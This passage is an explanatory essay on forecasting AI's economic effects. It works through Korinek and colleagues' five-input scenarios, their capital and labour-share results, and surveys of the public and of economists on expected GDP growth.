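A 2016 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* shows how hard it is to find this share. Researchers followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours and found that they spent 27 percent of the day with patients and 49 percent on records and desk work. If AI can take over only the records and desk work, physicians could treat up to about twice as many people. If only the time with patients has to stay human, they could treat up to 3.7 times as many, and if half of that time is also unnecessary, up to 7.4 times as many.

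A sceptical argument from 2026 is that nobody has measured the necessary share, because time studies record what people do and not what the work requires. Some paperwork may be pointless even without AI, and some conversations with patients could be shorter. The proposed remedy is frontier analysis, a set of methods from the 1970s that compare organisations to find the least input any of them uses to achieve a given result. For example, if three similar clinics use 60, 45 and 30 staff hours to treat the same number of patients equally well, the work requires at most 30 hours.

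The argument is right about entire occupations, and it is a serious problem for anyone who calculates a limit on growth from time-use data, but it goes too far for single tasks. In the Swedish mammogram trial, radiologists found more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, so at least that much of the usual reading was unnecessary once they had AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes even closer to the proposed measurement because it measured human time for a fixed result. METR randomly assigned participants one of two AI models and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. This was a small pilot with only one task.

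Such experiments can only set an upper limit on the human time a task needs, because someone may later find a way to use less. Frontier analysis has the same limitation, and it can also make a clinic look more efficient just because its patients are healthier. The necessary share also changes as AI improves, laws change, and customers become more or less willing to deal with a machine, so a single measurement would soon be out of date. Researchers could learn more by repeating METR's experiment with each new model on common tasks, such as closing a company's monthly accounts, and tracking how quickly the human time falls.

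## Forecasts of the economic effect

A forecast of AI's economic effect has to combine what AI can do, how much people use it and how much each use saves. Korinek and colleagues do this with a short list of numbers that anyone can change in an online tool. They wrote their paper for Anthropic, which sells AI and benefits if people expect the technology to transform the economy. One of the starting values comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Both are reasons to check the inputs closely.

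### Five inputs

Each scenario is mainly a set of paths for five numbers:

- **Tasks affected:** the share of the economy's tasks that AI can help with or perform, weighting each task by what employers paid for it before AI.
- **Share of instances done with AI:** how often people or firms actually use AI for those tasks.
- **Gain on each instance:** how much AI lowers the cost of doing the task once, whether it helps a worker or replaces one.
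- **Share automated:** the fraction of those instances that AI does in place of a person.
- **New tasks created:** how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI takes over.

The first three determine the gain in total factor productivity (TFP). In the middle scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks by the start of 2030, and people use it for 40 percent of the instances. The gain on each is 0.45 in logarithms, which means that the cost falls by 36 percent. Labour receives 60 percent of income, so multiplying by 0.6 turns a share of pay into a share of all spending:

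0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

TFP therefore rises by about 3 percent. The other two inputs don't appear in this formula, because a given saving raises TFP by the same amount whether a clerk works faster or a machine does the work. Those inputs affect how much capital the economy needs and how workers and owners of capital divide the gain.

### Where the rest of the GDP gain comes from

GDP rises by 8.3 percent in the middle scenario, far more than TFP. Most of the difference comes from extra capital. The economy has 13.8 percent more equipment, buildings and software than it would have without AI, which adds a little over 5 percent to output. Slightly higher unemployment lowers output by about half a percent.

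Higher productivity always encourages some investment, but automation also requires investment in the machines that do the work. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who costs $1,000 a week with computing that costs $990. The firm saves $10 a week. If the clerk finds another job and produces $1,000 worth of something else, GDP rises by $1,000 a week. Only $10 of that is a gain in efficiency, because the other $990 pays for the computing.

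The amount of capital is a weak point in the forecast. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 times yearly GDP, so 13.8 percent more capital in 2030 is worth roughly $16 trillion. Building that in three and a half years would take about 14 percent of GDP a year, compared with ordinary investment of about 24 percent in the model. The same calculation for the extreme scenario gives about $66 trillion, or two years of GDP. An increase that large by 2030 is hard to believe unless new capital becomes much cheaper.

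Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the supply of capital responds more than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that much of the new capital is computing, which companies can build in a year or two with money from around the world. With a much less responsive supply, the middle scenario's GDP gain falls to 6.4 percent, and average wages end up 1.6 percent lower than without AI.

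### Three versions of 2030

| At the start of 2030 | Mild | Middle | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost reduction on each instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
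| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The mild scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the middle one is comparable to Aghion and Bunel's.

Labour's share of income falls because everything an employer used to pay workers for an automated task now goes to the owners of the machines, even if the employer saves little. In the middle scenario, AI automates 9 percent of paid work (75 percent of 12 percent), and new tasks replace a quarter of that. Workers have a net loss of nearly 7 percent of their tasks, which lowers their share of income from 60 percent to about 56 percent.

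Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that labour's income need not fall when its share does. In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is a third larger, so their total income is almost the same as it would be without AI. But the total pay of people in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower, while everyone else's is higher.

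The unemployment figures are less reliable than the GDP figures because they depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust, which economists disagree about. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If their wages adjusted immediately, 2.6 percent would be unemployed, but the rest would earn 42 percent less than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, 24 percent would be unemployed and the rest would earn slightly more than without AI. In all these cases, the GDP gain is between 29 and 37 percent.

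### Slow inputs, fast results

Because the inputs multiply, the result can accelerate even if each input rises steadily. If AI affects twice as many tasks, people use it twice as often for each task, and each use saves twice as much, the total gain is eight times as large (2 × 2 × 2). Someone who tracked only one of these inputs would see only a doubling.

The table applies the TFP formula to the paths that Korinek and colleagues assume. In these paths, the first two inputs follow S-shaped curves, and the gain on each instance stays constant or rises linearly. The simple formula slightly overstates the largest gains.

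| TFP gain from AI | Mild | Middle | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Start of 2028 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Start of 2029 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| Start of 2030 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |

Korinek and colleagues stress that almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. At the start of 2027, TFP is only about half a percent higher in the extreme scenario than in the mild one, too little to see in the national figures. Extra capital makes the gap in GDP larger, probably between 1 and 2 percent, but an ordinary good or bad year could hide it. During 2027, AI adds about 0.1 percentage points to TFP growth in the mild scenario, 0.5 in the middle one and 1.9 in the extreme one. Productivity growth ordinarily varies by about one percentage point, so even the 2027 data might not distinguish the mild scenario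 from the middle one. Fairly calm statistics in 2026 are therefore consistent with both a small effect and the early part of a very large one.

Anthropic's economists told Axios that the next year or two could reveal which scenario is unfolding, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

The acceleration isn't inevitable, because the gain comes from three inputs multiplied together, and any one of them can limit it by ceasing to rise. If people in 2030 still used AI in only 10 percent of the cases where they could, the middle scenario's TFP gain would be 0.8 percent instead of 3.2 percent, even if the other two inputs rose as the scenario assumes.

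The starting point is uncertain too. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and was used 10 percent of the times people did those tasks, or for 1.4 percent of paid work. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, Americans spent 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI at about that time. The two figures measure slightly different things, and workers may misjudge their hours. But if the survey is more accurate, use would have to grow less than twofold to reach the middle scenario's 12 percent, rather than more than eightfold.

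### Research in the model

Faster research contributes very little in any of the scenarios, mainly because of two assumptions in Korinek and colleagues' model. The first is that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so AI raises research spending only by making the economy larger. If GDP is 5 percent higher, so is research spending, and TFP growth rises from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. The second is that discoveries make people more productive at everything they do but never improve AI or automate another task.

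Korinek and colleagues therefore call the result "likely a lower bound", and Anthropic reports that more than one outside reviewer shared this concern. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, or that the mild one understated effects already visible in the data.

If self-improving AI suddenly became able to do most office work, a user of the model would enter more affected tasks and a larger gain on each. The extra output would then appear in the model as a gain from ordinary work. The model therefore can't predict whether a leap in AI research will happen, or measure how much of the eventual growth it would have caused. It is much better at showing what else would have to happen for a leap to raise output. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 still needs separate forecasts of use and investment.

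### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. They then ran each person's answers through the model.

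The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, close to the middle scenario, but the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. No respondent forecast GDP directly, and the figure covers only the 3,259 who answered all five questions for 2030.

The answers about AI's abilities depend heavily on the wording. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the researchers translate into 71 percent of cognitive work. But when they asked people in cognitive occupations about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 percent of their hours. Using 27 percent instead of 71 would cut the implied TFP gain by more than 60 percent. People may know their own work better, or may not want to think of it as replaceable.

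### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected growth forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants spent an average of eight hours on it. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it, so people with a particular interest in AI may be overrepresented.

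Participants considered three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, costs no more, and is equally reliable. Economists gave this case an average probability of 14 percent, moderate progress 47 percent, and slow progress 39 percent.

| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
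| 2025–2029, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

After five years, an economy growing at 3.3 percent a year would be about 6.5 percent larger than one growing at 2 percent. So even if AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects a smaller gain by 2030 than in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, partly because the most capable systems might arrive only at the end of the period.

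Economists' reasons for caution mostly concerned use and investment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, lists the decades earlier technologies took to spread, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political instability. Participants with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs.

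Those reasons explain a slow start better than they explain the forecasts for 2050. The median economist's figures imply that GDP in 2050 would be only 25 percent higher with rapid progress than in the overall forecast. Yet in the earlier calculation with Barnett's figures, output rose by about half if AI did only the tasks people can do remotely, even if tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all. For the gain to be as small as 25 percent, firms would have to leave much of AI's ability unused for twenty years, or many people would have to stop working. Economists do expect some people to stop working, since their median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 is 55 percent with rapid progress, compared with 58 percent overall. They were also unsure about growth, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent a year for the late 2040s with rapid progress.

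### Disagreement about effects, not arrival

Karger and colleagues then asked why the economists' forecasts differ. The economists may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what effects equally capable AI would have. The researchers pooled all the forecasts of GDP growth for 2030, including each person's stated uncertainty, and divided the total variation into four parts.

| Source of variation in economists' forecasts | Share |
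|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given AI's abilities | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given AI's abilities | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI's abilities | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI's abilities | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty, some of which would exist without AI because nobody can foresee recessions. Their disagreements with one another are almost entirely about the effects of capable AI.

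The 0.3 percent is probably too low because the calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one category. An economist sure of slow progress and one sure of moderate progress are therefore counted as agreeing about AI's abilities. Economists disagreed more about the chance of slow progress than about the chance of rapid progress. A rough calculation from their medians and quartiles suggests that separating the categories would raise the share to about 1.5 percent, still far below 16 percent.

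Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have pictured different abilities under the same label. The survey may also have missed people with the most extreme views. Someone who expects rapid progress to bring growth of 30 percent a year would care much more about whether that progress happens. The finding is therefore good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with people who expect a leap.

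A later survey supports the finding. In February 2026, members of a separate panel gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than participants in the main study had, but made similar economic forecasts. Better AI may therefore not change economists' forecasts until they see evidence that firms are using it and producing more.

### Forecasting one input at a time

Forecasters who give only a final GDP figure make it hard to learn from their mistakes. A forecast of 8 percent could be right by accident if AI affected more tasks than expected but firms used it less than expected. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* recommends watching which assumptions hold in the real economy. It starts from the gap between Acemoglu's draft estimate of 0.71 percent over ten years and Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches 18 percent a year.

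Three inputs contribute almost equally to the gap between Korinek and colleagues' mild and extreme scenarios. On a logarithmic scale, the number of tasks affected accounts for 31 percent of the difference in total factor productivity (TFP), the share of task instances done with AI for 37 percent, and the gain on each instance for 33 percent. Even a perfect forecast of which tasks AI will be able to do would therefore leave most of the difference uncertain.

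Forecasters can therefore write down a value for each input and say what evidence would change it. The table shows the values that the scenarios' paths imply for the start of 2028, well before the largest differences in GDP appear.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Mild, 2028 | Middle, 2028 | Extreme, 2028 | Evidence to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 14% | 16% | 20% | 29% | Tests on ordinary paid work, weighted by pay |
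| Share of instances done with AI | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% | Firms' records and surveys of hours |
| Cost reduction on each | 26–36% | 26% | 32% | 45% | Trials that include checking and failures |

The share automated and the number of new tasks are harder to track, partly because Anthropic's records end when Claude replies. For new tasks, Korinek and colleagues rely on a historical estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987 but ran at about half that rate over the next thirty years. Forecasters who expect AI to create no new tasks should explain why it would differ so much from earlier technologies.

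Forecasters should change only the inputs that new evidence bears on. Suppose that after a new model is released, a forecaster raises the share of tasks that AI will affect by 2030 from 30 to 50 percent. The middle scenario's TFP gain rises from 3.2 to 5.4 percent. If surveys then show that firms will use AI for only 20 percent of the instances of those tasks instead of 40, the estimate falls to 2.7 percent, below the original 3.2.

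An observation should change a forecast more when its probability differs more between scenarios. Suppose a forecaster thinks the mild and extreme scenarios are equally likely, and sees a year of ordinary productivity growth. If such a year had a 90 percent chance in the mild scenario and an 85 percent chance in the extreme one, the probability of the mild scenario rises only from 50 to 51 percent. In 2029, an ordinary year might have a 90 percent chance in the mild scenario but only a 2 percent chance in the extreme one. Observing one would then raise the probability of the mild scenario to 98 percent.

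Forecasters also need to say whether they expect the inputs to rise together. Suppose each of the three inputs behind the middle scenario's TFP gain is equally likely to be half or one and a half times its expected value. If they vary independently, the average gain is still 3.2 percent. If they are always all low or all high, the gain is either 0.4 or 10.9 percent, and the average is 5.7 percent. Better AI tends to raise all three, so multiplying the best guesses for each input can understate the average gain, and it doesn't show how large the gain could be.
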